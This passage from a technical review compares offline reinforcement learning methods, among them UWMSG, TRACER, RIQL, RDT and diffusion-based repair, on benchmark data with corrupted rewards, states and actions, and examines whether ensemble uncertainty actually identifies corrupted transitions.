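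A second comparison removes only the entropy weight, on Walker2d and HalfCheetah with random and adversarial simultaneous corruption. Yang, Wang and colleagues report better performance with the weight, again in plots. However, a weight below 1 also shrinks the whole inference loss relative to the critics' bootstrapped loss, which could explain part of the gain. Giving every transition the average weight would separate this effect from that of weighting transitions by entropy.

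The Huber threshold can matter more than either component. On Hopper with reversed rewards, Yang, Wang and colleagues tried four values of $\kappa$ with two seeds each:

| $\kappa$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER's score | 82.2 | 61.3 | 56.7 | 51.3 |

The best and worst values give scores 31 points apart. In the main tests, RIQL and TRACER differed by only 1.5 points on this task. Another table in the paper gives the tuned score as 71.7. With random next states, the best score was 57.5 at $\kappa=0.1$ and the worst was 44.0 at $\kappa=1$, though the best had a standard error of 13.0. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that TRACER needs a low threshold, so that large errors count in proportion to their size rather than to the square of their size.

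### Higher corruption rates

Yang, Wang and colleagues also varied the rate of random simultaneous corruption on Hopper's medium-replay data. The second column, calculated from the rate, gives the number of transitions with a false reward or next state.

| Rate per element | False targets | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 43.9 ± 10.3 | 79.6 ± 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 55.9 ± 5.7 | 64.0 ± 3.0 |
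| 0.3 | 51% | 22.5 ± 10.0 | 28.8 ± 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 21.6 ± 6.2 | 25.9 ± 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.6 ± 1.8 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |

TRACER scored higher at every rate, but 61% of its total advantage comes from the lowest rate. RIQL's score at that rate is also suspicious, since RIQL did better with twice as much corruption. If the ± values are standard errors, as they are for the same scores at 0.3 in the paper's main table, only the gain at 0.1 exceeds twice its standard error.

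TRACER's score falls by three-quarters here as corruption rises, although the paper describes the decline as slight. At a corruption rate of 0.5, TRACER scores barely above the 18.5 that behaviour cloning scored at a rate of 0.3.

Both methods lose more than half of their score between corruption rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the range in which false targets become the majority. A loss that follows the median tolerates a minority of outliers but can fail once they outnumber the accurate targets. This could explain the drop, but one dataset is not enough to establish the cause, and small random errors in the next state may not act like outliers.

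### Mazes and expert data

TRACER's lead was larger on four further datasets. The attack was again random and simultaneous. The corruption rate was the usual 0.3 for the two robots but 0.2 for the mazes, where the noise in states and next states was also smaller.

| Dataset | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antmaze, medium "play" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 ± 3.7 |
| Antmaze, medium "diverse" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 ± 1.4 |
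| Walker2d, medium-expert | 20.6 ± 3.4 | 23.6 ± 4.3 | 47.0 ± 6.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 1.8 | 55.5 ± 2.9 |

In the mazes, TRACER reached the goal in about one run in fourteen, compared with about seven in ten for IQL on clean data. The task is very sensitive to false rewards, because the only true reward is a 1 at the goal and the random replacements can be at least thirty times as large.

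The medium-expert results are the best evidence that TRACER improves on RIQL. They also show how much more damaging combined corruption can be than any single type. In tests by Yang, Zhong and colleagues, RIQL scored above 100 on the same Walker2d data under each of the four random attacks alone.

This comparison omits behaviour cloning, which might have scored highest on Walker2d. Only false states and actions can harm it, and Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that it scored 106.2 on the Walker2d data with false states and 89.5 with false actions. Both together would presumably lower the score further, but it would have to fall by almost half from 89.5 to drop below TRACER's 47.0. On Hopper, behaviour cloning scored 52.7 with false states and 50.4 with false actions, slightly less than TRACER scored under all four attacks.

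## Whether uncertainty singles out corrupted transitions

UWMSG and TRACER both reduce the influence of transitions that look uncertain. This targets corrupted data only if corrupted transitions tend to look more uncertain than clean ones. TRACER's entropy weight relies on that assumption. The theory behind UWMSG doesn't need it, because its weights don't depend on the recorded rewards or next states. Experimenters can test the assumption because they know which transitions they altered, and the papers that introduced RIQL and TRACER each include such a test.

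### The penalty on attacked transitions

Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured how far the $\alpha$-quantile of the critics' estimates lay below their mean in the attacked and clean parts of a dataset. This penalty was larger for the attacked part, which they attributed to higher variance in the estimates there. It grew when they added critics or lowered the quantile.

That growth is not evidence of better detection. If the estimates are roughly normal, the penalty is a constant times their standard deviation, and the ensemble size and quantile change only the constant. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 on clean transitions and 1.2 on attacked ones. With five critics, using the second-lowest estimate gives penalties of 0.50 on clean transitions and 0.60 on attacked ones, while using the lowest gives 1.18 and 1.42. Switching to the lowest estimate therefore widens the gap between the penalties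 but leaves their ratio at 1.2.

More critics do measure the disagreement more precisely. If the critics' estimates are normally distributed, their standard deviation is typically off by about a third with five critics, a quarter with ten, and a tenth with fifty. UWMSG uses ten, so this error would often hide a real 20% difference in disagreement between two transitions.

The comparison also treats each part of the dataset as a whole, so it does not show how much the uncertainty values in the two parts overlap. The result may not hold for UWMSG, because its critics train towards separate targets, while RIQL's all train towards the same one.

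How well uncertainty singles out corrupted transitions probably depends on which part of the transition is corrupted. In the IQL experiments by Yang, Zhong and colleagues, corrupted next states produced many extreme bootstrapped targets, while corrupted rewards hardly changed the distribution of targets. A measure that responds to unusual targets should therefore detect corrupted next states more easily than corrupted rewards.

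### TRACER's entropy test

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether corrupted transitions have higher entropy than clean ones on data with simultaneous corruption. Every 50 epochs of a 3,000-epoch run, they drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted transitions, and counted the batches in which the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. The agents had no access to the corruption labels. The researchers plotted the counts over three seeds and described them in the text as an "oscillating upward trend". Corrupted data also tended to have higher entropy when they removed the entropy weight from TRACER.

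The version without the weight is better evidence, because the weighting itself could cause some of the upward trend. The weight reduces the inference loss's smoothing effect on transitions with high entropy, so their entropy may stay high.

Two features of the test affect what it measures. First, TRACER's critics take the reward as an input, and a random reward of −25 is far outside the usual range on these robots. The critics may give scattered outputs just because the number is unusual, in which case a false reward of ordinary size would not stand out. Second, in about 14% of the corrupted transitions, only the next state is false, and the critics do not take it as an input. Corruption can change the entropy of those transitions only through the effect of their false targets on training.

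### Averages of 32 and single transitions

The test compares averages, but the weight applies to single transitions. Averaging removes most of the variation between transitions and leaves the difference in means, so the corrupted half can have the higher average uncertainty in nearly every batch even when the two groups largely overlap.

Suppose entropy is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in corrupted and clean transitions, and the corrupted mean is 0.3 standard deviations higher. If we draw one transition at random from each group, the difference in their entropies has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ in the same units, so the corrupted one has the higher entropy with probability $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt2)$, or 58%. If we instead average 32 transitions from each group, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/32}=0.25$, so the corrupted average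 is higher with probability $\Phi(0.3/0.25)$, or 88%.

| Difference in means (standard deviations) | Corrupted transition has higher entropy than a clean one | Average of 32 corrupted is higher than average of 32 clean | Corrupted transitions caught if 10% of clean ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 66% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 88% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 98% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 76% | over 99.9% | 39% |

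Flagging at random would catch 10% in the last column. Under these assumptions, even a batch result of 99% would correspond to only 66% for single transitions.

A few extreme values can also raise the average entropy of corrupted transitions above that of clean ones. If one corrupted transition in twenty had an entropy ten standard deviations too high and the rest looked exactly like clean ones, the corrupted half would still have the higher average entropy in about 87% of batches. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that entropy can "effectively distinguish" corrupted data from clean data, but their test supports only a difference on average.

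Research on mislabelled training data usually evaluates detection one example at a time. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), for instance, treats it as binary classification. TRACER or UWMSG could be evaluated the same way without new training runs if the experimenters have kept the critics and the list of altered transitions.

### Evidence from mislabelled examples

Wrong labels in image classification are similar to corrupted rewards and next states in offline reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) found that the uncertainty of an ensemble combined with dropout was very effective at identifying wrong labels across several datasets and kinds of noise. This makes the assumption behind UWMSG and TRACER reasonable, but later studies found several limits.

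One problem with using uncertainty to identify corrupted transitions is that networks eventually memorise wrong labels. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, note that by the end of training, noisy examples look the same as clean ones. They found that timing can still distinguish them, because the members of an ensemble learn a clean example at about the same stage of training but memorise a mislabelled one at very different stages. UWMSG and TRACER use only the current disagreement or entropy and keep no history of when each member learned an example.

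Critics in offline reinforcement learning have many chances to memorise their training data. With three million steps and batches of 256, TRACER uses each of the 202,000 transitions in HalfCheetah's medium-replay data about 3,800 times. But critics of this kind have on the order of 100,000 weights, too few to store every false target exactly, and the targets keep changing as the critics learn. This may be why TRACER's entropy signal did not fade as the classifiers' signal does.

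In one genomics study, false labels raised uncertainty most in the classes that contained them, but they also raised it for correctly labelled sequences in those classes and in others. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) swapped some of the labels of two classes of DNA sequence and left four other classes alone. With 15% of the labels swapped, the spread of predictions on clean test sequences from the two affected classes rose 16- to 64-fold. The ensemble's spread on the untouched classes also rose, about fivefold with 15% of the labels swapped and about twelvefold with half swapped.

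Clean data that is hard to learn can also be mistaken for corrupted data. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that mislabelled medical images often keep a high entropy during training, but that hard images with correct labels may too. Its method therefore also tracks how consistently the model's predictions match the label.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports results for photographs labelled by many people. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. A detector recovered 11–18% of the wrong labels on these hard images and 39% on the others. When the experimenters added visual noise to held-out images without changing any training labels, a disagreement-based estimate overstated the label noise by 13 to 19 percentage points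 on one dataset and by 23 to 46 on another. A corrupted state could mislead a critic in the same way, by making a correct reward look suspect.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that detection results also depend on the model used, so a method that works with one kind of network may not work with a Q-function ensemble.

### When uncertainty points to the wrong transitions

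If all the critics fit a false reward closely, as in the earlier example of an action worth 3 with a recorded reward of 28, the ensemble's uncertainty is low and the transition keeps its full weight.

Rare clean transitions look uncertain because critics disagree more where data is scarce, as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. In medium-replay data, the rare transitions include the best ones.

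Suppose the critics' disagreement is 2 on ordinary clean transitions, 3 on corrupted ones and 10 on a few clean records of a skilful recovery from a stumble. With $\mu$ at 0.5, UWMSG gives these transitions weights of 1, 0.44 and 0.04. Corrupted transitions get less weight than ordinary clean ones, as intended, but each still counts eleven times as much as a record of the recovery. The theory would also reduce the recovery's weight, but if all the recovery's labels are true, this gives correct data less influence on training.

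**Random outcomes resemble corruption.** Suppose half the records of an action lead to a return of 100 and half to 300. The environment may be random, or the true return may always be 300 and an attacker may have altered half the records. The dataset is the same in both cases, so entropy can't distinguish them. Ensemble disagreement is less affected by this problem because it is a poor measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The published tests barely examine the problem because the D4RL robot tasks have little natural randomness.

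**An adversary can make consistent changes.** The attacks in the RIQL and TRACER papers alter randomly chosen transitions, so false records are usually surrounded by true ones that contradict them. An attacker with the same budget could instead alter every record of one manoeuvre in the same way. No true records of that manoeuvre would then remain to contradict the false ones, so the corruption would not make the critics disagree.

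No detector can always succeed in this case. Zhang and colleagues construct two environments that produce the same dataset, so a detector must give the same output for both and is wrong in one of them.

**Most transitions may be corrupted.** The standard simultaneous attack affects 76% of transitions, but each element is still true in 70% of all transitions. A corrupted transition has on average 1.6 false elements and 2.4 true ones, so down-weighting the whole transition suppresses more true elements than false ones. This favours methods that assess or repair each element separately.

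### Whether a tendency is enough

Weighting can arguably help without classifying each transition as corrupted or clean, because the learner benefits as long as corrupted transitions get less weight on average. Experiments on images support this. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) ranks training examples by their estimated effect on a model in order to find wrong labels. With 5% of labels wrong, one method had an average precision of about 0.33 (random ranking would score about 0.05), so many of the examples it ranked highly had correct labels. Removing the top 5% of examples by this method still raised test accuracy by 1.45 percentage points, and removing the top 10% raised it by 3.20 points.

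The benefit depends on how much more uncertain corrupted transitions tend to be and how steeply the weights fall with uncertainty. With weights of $e^{-H}$, as in TRACER, if the entropies $H$ have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean is 0.3 higher for corrupted transitions, clean transitions get $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ times as much weight on average. If 30% of the transitions are corrupted, they then get 24% of the total weight. If 76% are corrupted, they get 70%.

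These weights also vary so much between transitions that the dataset carries about as much information as an equally weighted one a little over a third of its size. This loss may be acceptable on a large dataset, because more data reduces random error but does not remove a bias from corruption. On a small dataset, the weights could easily do more harm than good. If the standard deviation of $H$ were 0.1 instead, with the same relative difference between the groups, almost no information would be lost, but the corrupted share would fall only from 30% to 29.4%.

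The reply works for random corruption, where there is probably a weak tendency for uncertainty to be higher on corrupted transitions. It fails if that tendency reverses, as it could when an attacker makes consistent changes or when the valuable transitions are rare.

### Detecting and repairing transitions directly

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, measured detection one record at a time, but their detector does not use the critics' uncertainty. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict how much noise a sample contains. They apply it to short stretches of a recorded run, eleven time steps long in the main experiments, and flag the middle step if the predicted noise is large.

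An ordinary diffusion model detected some corrupted records early in training but soon overfitted to them, much as classifiers memorise wrong labels. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training the detector only on data with a lot of added noise, which hides most of the difference between clean and corrupted samples. This detector missed far fewer corrupted records, and its scores for clean and corrupted records differed clearly on all nine datasets they plotted.

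Detection improved greatly as the model received more neighbouring time steps, up to three on either side, and then levelled off. A false joint angle can look plausible by itself but implausible next to the angles just before and after it. UWMSG and TRACER treat each transition separately, so they do not make this comparison.

An even simpler check would work on the RIQL and TRACER benchmark. Each state is stored twice, as the next state of one transition and the state of the following one, and the attacks alter the two copies independently. If the transitions are still in order, a mismatch shows that at least one copy is corrupted, but not which. Liu and colleagues store each state only once, so a corrupted state affects both transitions equally and produces no mismatch. A faulty sensor would probably also cause the same error in both transitions.

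Good detection did not guarantee good policies. When Liu and colleagues removed the flagged records and trained IQL and RIQL on the rest, scores did not improve consistently, and a stricter threshold did not help. They also used the true labels to remove the corrupted records that the detector had missed. The resulting dataset was clean but smaller, and it gave worse results than one in which a second diffusion model had repaired the flagged records. They conclude that removal loses too much information. This also limits what weighting could achieve in the same setting, because giving every corrupted record its ideal weight of zero is equivalent to removing it.

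Repair raised the average score over twelve datasets with random state corruption from 24.9 to 37.4 for IQL and from 24.7 to 40.2 for RIQL. The attack on several elements at once was milder than TRACER's in one respect, because it corrupted the state, action and reward of the same 30% of time steps and left the other 70% intact.

Assuming Gaussian noise, Liu and colleagues calculate that the detector's signal is proportional to the square of the corruption's size, so an error half as large produces a quarter of the signal. They also expect difficulties in environments where the state changes abruptly. The detector also needs a threshold. They show that 0.20 works best on Walker2d by comparing the repaired data with the clean original, which someone whose data was corrupted in practice would not have.

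## How the methods compare under one protocol, and what they cost

The originally reported gains of UWMSG and TRACER come from tests with different datasets, attacks and baselines. Yang, Wang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a common test, with tables that cover both methods and six others on the medium-replay data, with 30% of each element corrupted at scale 1 and four seeds per score. The averages below for single-element corruption cover twelve combinations of robot and element, and those for simultaneous corruption cover three robots under random and adversarial corruption.

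| Method | Random, one element | Adversarial, one element | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 20.5 | 15.98 |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 21.7 | 0.65 |
| MSG | 17.0 | 13.7 | 7.53 |
| UWMSG | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.11 |
| CQL | 35.5 | 26.6 | 4.66 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 | 18.28 |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 56.2 | 20.27 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 58.1 | 24.54 |

The three methods that copy recorded actions, giving some more weight than others (IQL, RIQL and TRACER), score highest in every column. UWMSG beats behaviour cloning only under random single-element corruption. When all four elements are corrupted, value learning adds little for any method. TRACER scores 8.6 points above behaviour cloning, and RIQL scores 4.3 points above it.

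The single-element scores for EDAC and MSG exactly match those reported by Yang, Zhong and colleagues. The baselines in those two columns were therefore probably copied from the earlier study and compared with new runs of TRACER.

### UWMSG by corrupted element

UWMSG's lead over MSG comes mostly from false rewards. The next table averages the three robots.

| Corrupted element | MSG, random | UWMSG, random | MSG, adversarial | UWMSG, adversarial |
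|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.1 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Action | 38.3 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 23.3 |
| Reward | 20.3 | 52.8 | 26.6 | 36.4 |
| Next state | 7.2 | 3.1 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

About three-quarters of UWMSG's total gain comes from the tests with false rewards. With random next states it does worse than MSG, although Ye and colleagues designed it for both kinds of corruption. Their ranking hardly matters here, because both methods fail compared with behaviour cloning, which never uses the next state and averages 23.8.

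Under simultaneous corruption, UWMSG scores below MSG in four of six cases. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results there to its design, which handles corruption only in rewards and next states. That can't be the whole explanation, because UWMSG also fails when only next states are corrupted.

A second study replicated the result for rewards. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) reran UWMSG on the full medium-replay data in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. They got an average of 51.3 with random rewards and 47.4 with random actions, within two points of the scores above. Their study shares authors with the UWMSG and RIQL papers, so it is not an independent replication, but it is also unlikely to be unfair to UWMSG.

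### Why the original results looked better

Ye and colleagues reported that UWMSG roughly doubled MSG's average return. Converting their returns to normalised scores shows where the two sets of results agree.

| Setting | Original data and attack | Original MSG | Original UWMSG | Common-protocol MSG | Common-protocol UWMSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random reward | Medium, 20% | 37.2 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 35.6 |
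| Walker2d, random reward | Medium-replay, 30% | 11.7 | 47.7 | 18.4 | 62.0 |
| Hopper, random reward | Medium-replay, 20% | 49.8 | 62.7 | 24.9 | 60.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random next state | Medium, 20%, scale 2 | 4.0 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Walker2d, random next state | Medium-replay, 10%, scale 0.5 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Hopper, random next state | Medium-replay, 10%, scale 0.5 | 48.3 | 65.6 | 12.4 | 6.1 |
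| HalfCheetah, adversarial next state | Medium, 30%, scale 1.2 | 1.6 | 35.6 | −1.5 | 5.0 |

Only the Walker2d row with random rewards has the same dataset, rate and scale in both studies. The gain persists there, at 44 points under the common protocol compared with 36 originally.

For next-state corruption on Walker2d and Hopper, the obvious difference is the size of the attack. The common protocol corrupts three times as many transitions, with noise twice as large. Even MSG handled the milder attack, but neither method handles the stronger one.

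The common protocol's next-state attacks are slightly milder on HalfCheetah, measured by corruption rate times scale, so the HalfCheetah result needs another explanation. The dataset may be responsible, since HalfCheetah's medium data has about a million transitions of fairly uniform behaviour, while medium-replay has 202,000 of mixed quality. Tuning could also explain it. Ye and colleagues tuned the uncertainty ratio $\mu$ for each robot and attack, and their largest gain against next-state attacks came on HalfCheetah with the smallest value they tried. The TRACER paper lists TRACER's settings for every attack but gives no $\mu$ for UWMSG. A run that changed only the dataset and another that changed only $\mu$ would settle the question.

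### TRACER against RIQL

When only one element of the data is corrupted, TRACER outscores RIQL by 1.0 points under random corruption and 1.9 under adversarial corruption. Yang, Wang and colleagues count 18 wins for TRACER in 24 comparisons, but two of the 18 are ties, so its record is 16 wins, 2 ties and 6 losses.

| Corrupted element | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|
| State | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 65.4 |
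| Reward | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Next state | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Simultaneous | 20.3 | 24.5 |

TRACER's entire lead comes from its results on corrupted states and actions. This partly fits its design, since its observation networks cover states and actions but not next states. The networks also cover rewards, but this seems to add nothing to its lead.

Over all 24 comparisons, the average lead is 1.5 points. Its standard error is about 1.0 if the published ± figures are standard deviations over four seeds, and about 1.9 if they are standard errors, so chance could explain the lead in either case. The clearest individual differences are in opposite directions. On HalfCheetah, TRACER is better by 6.9 points with random states and worse by 3.6 with random rewards.

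The results under simultaneous corruption favour TRACER more. It leads in all six cases, by an average of 4.3 points. If the methods were equally good, a lead in all six would happen about once in 64 times. But the standard error of that average is 2.7, if the ± figures are standard errors as the caption labels them. Only two of the six leads exceed twice their own standard error: 3.1 points on HalfCheetah with random corruption and 8.0 on Walker2d with adversarial corruption. The lead on Hopper with adversarial corruption is 0.09. The much larger gains on medium-expert data are better evidence for TRACER. It also scored higher than IQL and RIQL on a lane-following task in the driving simulator CARLA, again under random simultaneous corruption.

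The comparison may be slightly unfair to TRACER when only one element of the data is corrupted, because TRACER ran those tests with hyperparameters that suited RIQL. After further tuning of the Huber threshold on Hopper, with two seeds, TRACER led in seven of eight settings instead of five.

A lead of one or two points is also small compared with how much RIQL's scores vary between studies. On Hopper with random noise in the states, RIQL scores 62.4 in the TRACER paper, 44.1 in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* and 34.0 in the study by Xu and colleagues. The last score is lower because Xu and colleagues store each state once, so a corrupted state is also a corrupted next state, and because they train for a third as long. The sharpness-aware study uses RIQL's code and the same kind of noise, but its score for RIQL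 is still 18 points lower than the TRACER paper's.

### Running time

Two studies report the time for one epoch of 1,000 training steps. Yang, Wang and colleagues give times for Hopper. They took the baseline times from the RIQL study and rescaled their own measurement of TRACER to match. Xu and colleagues timed training on Walker2d, using older hardware.

| Method | Hopper, seconds per epoch | Walker2d, seconds per epoch |
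|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| IQL | 8.7 | – |
| RIQL | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| MSG | 12.0 | – |
| EDAC | 14.1 | – |
| UWMSG | – | 22.2 |
| TRACER | 19.4 | – |
| CQL | 22.8 | 33.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 28.9 | 44.0 |

RIQL takes almost no longer than IQL. TRACER takes 2.1 times as long as RIQL because its critics produce 32 values per transition and it also trains the observation networks. UWMSG takes 1.5 times as long as RIQL. If that ratio carried over to the first column, UWMSG would take about 14 seconds there, not much longer than MSG. A small difference would be expected, since UWMSG only adds a standard deviation and a division.

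At these rates, 3,000 epochs take 7.7 hours with RIQL, 10 with MSG and 16 with TRACER. TRACER's actual runs averaged 40.6 hours on the three robots, using an RTX 3090 graphics card, and 51 hours on CARLA. The rescaled 16-hour figure is useful for comparing methods but understates how long TRACER's published code takes to run.

The Decision Transformer is slow per epoch but needs far fewer epochs. Xu and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs in 1.2 hours, compared with 4.1 hours for 1,000 epochs of RIQL and 6.2 hours for UWMSG.

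### Choosing settings without a clean environment

Tuning adds to the training time because all these methods have settings that greatly change the outcome, and the published scores depend on choosing them well. On Hopper with adversarial corruption, TRACER uses four combinations of quantile and Huber threshold for five attacks, with thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5. Choosing settings from TRACER's table would require knowing which element of the data was corrupted and whether the corruption was random or adversarial.

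The owner of a corrupted log usually has no simulator in which to compare settings, and the obvious substitutes have flaws of their own.

One way to choose a setting is to pick the one with the highest estimated value, but that estimate comes from the corrupted data and depends directly on the setting. For a fixed ensemble, MSG's lower bound rises whenever its penalty multiplier falls, so this method would always lead to the least pessimistic setting.

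Another option is to hold back some transitions and measure prediction error on them. But the held-back records are corrupted too, so the wrong model can have the lower error. Suppose every true reward is 5 and the attack replaces 30% of rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. On the held-back records, a model that predicts the true value, 5, has a mean squared error of 97.5, while a model that predicts 3.5, the average of the corrupted rewards, has an error of 95.3.

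A third option is to artificially corrupt a similar clean dataset, find the best settings on it, and use them on the real data. This requires such a dataset, a simulator for it, and a good guess about the real corruption.

A short trial in the real environment would help, but comparing four thresholds on Hopper, with two seeds per threshold and ten episodes per seed, takes up to 80,000 steps. That is a fifth of the size of the medium-replay dataset, so anyone who can safely collect that many clean steps should also consider training on them.

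The sensible fallback is to fix the settings in advance and report how the method does across many attacks. Xu and colleagues do this partly, choosing settings for a whole group of tasks rather than for each dataset. The existing tables don't allow a fair comparison of UWMSG, RIQL and TRACER, which would require each method to use one setting per robot or, better, one setting for everything.

### Sequence models

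Xu and colleagues avoid critics altogether. Their Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) starts from the Decision Transformer, which predicts each action from the preceding 20 steps and the total reward still to come, and adds three things:

1. During training, it randomly switches off parts of the internal representation of each input, so that the network does not rely on any one of them.
2. It also predicts rewards, and gives each recorded action or reward the weight $e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the prediction error. With $\beta$ at 1, the value for the locomotion tasks, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02.
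3. Halfway through training, it starts replacing actions or rewards whose errors are extreme outliers with its own predictions.

RDT's second step serves a similar purpose to UWMSG's weight but uses a different signal. UWMSG bases its weight on how much the critics disagree, regardless of what the record shows, while RDT uses the distance between the record and the prediction. RDT therefore gives a low weight to a false label on a common, well-learned action, which UWMSG would leave at full weight. Like ensemble disagreement, RDT's signal disappears if the network memorises the false label. In ablations on three tasks, the weighting seemed to contribute the most of RDT's three additions.

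These are the averages for random corruption on the locomotion tasks. The last row uses a tenth of the recorded runs and averages all three attacks.

| Data and corrupted element | Behaviour cloning | UWMSG | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, states | 26.2 | 8.2 | 22.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Full data, actions | 25.0 | 47.4 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Full data, rewards | 28.7 | 51.3 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 59.0 |
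| A tenth of the data | 9.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |

On the full data, RDT's advantage over RIQL comes entirely from corrupted states. RIQL is slightly ahead when actions or rewards are corrupted, even though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have needed more than the 1,000 epochs of training they used. With little data, the sequence models perform clearly better, and UWMSG is barely better than imitation.

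The study also covers a robot arm in a kitchen and a robotic hand, both with small datasets. Under random corruption, UWMSG scored 0.0 on every kitchen task and between −0.3 and 0.4 with the hand, where behaviour cloning often scored above 70. These scores probably reflect how ensembles perform on small, narrow datasets more than the effect of corruption, since SAC-N also did poorly with a robotic hand on clean data. Using a transformer in the policy improved RIQL but not UWMSG.

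RDT also has a tuning problem, because using it requires knowing what kind of corruption the data contains. It replaces actions only when the attack is on actions, and rewards only when the attack is on rewards. These tables include no published direct comparison between RDT and TRACER, and comparing scores across the two studies would be misleading because they define state corruption differently.

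### Changing the optimiser or the imitation loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation changes how the gradient is computed, not the data or the loss. At each update it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* applies this only to the state-value network, which then needs two passes per update instead of one. In an ablation with RIQL, using it on the policy or the critics alone lowered the score.

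| Corruption | IQL | IQL with the optimiser | RIQL | RIQL with the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

With three seeds, both gains for IQL are more than three times their standard error. The gains for RIQL are less than twice theirs. RIQL's score also fell in 4 of 12 settings, although the authors describe the improvement as consistent. The size of the first step varies tenfold across robots and attacks, so this method also needs a simulator for tuning. The study did not test EDAC, MSG, UWMSG or TRACER.

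*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) uses "corruption" differently, to mean poor actions in unaltered data. It replaces the squared error in IQL's imitation step with a loss that grows more slowly, and it samples actions with high estimated advantage more often. On Hopper's medium data, the new loss alone scored 61.1, about the same as behaviour cloning, and adding the resampling raised the score to 85.5. Hu reports the highest score reached so far in each run, which can't be identified without a simulator. If an agent's score varied around a steady mean with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 independent evaluations would overstate that mean by about 12.5 points.

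I expect the resampling to be risky when rewards are false. An inflated reward makes the recorded action look excellent, so the method would sample that record more often and give it more weight in the loss.

 That danger remains untested, since Hu ran no experiments on altered data.

### Repairing the data first

Liu and colleagues' dataset repair works with any learning method but requires training two diffusion models beforehand. It improves results when states are corrupted, when several elements are attacked, and when the corruption is adversarial. Each cell shows the average over twelve datasets before and after repair.

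| Attack | IQL | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: states, actions and rewards | 19.0 → 34.0 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 51.8 → 55.7 |
| Adversarial: states | 32.2 → 37.9 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 51.3 → 57.6 |
| Adversarial: states, actions and rewards | 33.6 → 42.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

After repair, RIQL beats IQL by at most three points in these rows and does worse in one, so a robust critic adds little once the data is cleaner. RDT gains least under random corruption, probably because it already corrects some of the data. Liu and colleagues did not test repair with EDAC, MSG, UWMSG or TRACER. Repair might help the ensemble methods most, since false states and next states harm them most. CQL, which also maximises a critic, rose from 0.9 to 10.2 after repair under the random attack on three elements.

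Papers from 2026 use other tasks. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) again uses weighting, this time for robot policies that learn by imitation. It gives more weight to samples in which a model can confidently pick out the recorded consequence of the action, which is harder when the sample is corrupted. Under combined corruption, ordinary imitation lost 12.9 percentage points on the LIBERO benchmark and 17.8 on RoboCasa, while the weighted version lost 6.8 and 9.8. In *Drift Q-Learning*, the new method had the highest success rate on the cube task at every share of random actions. In the maze, an older method, ReBRAC, did better until the share reached 40%.
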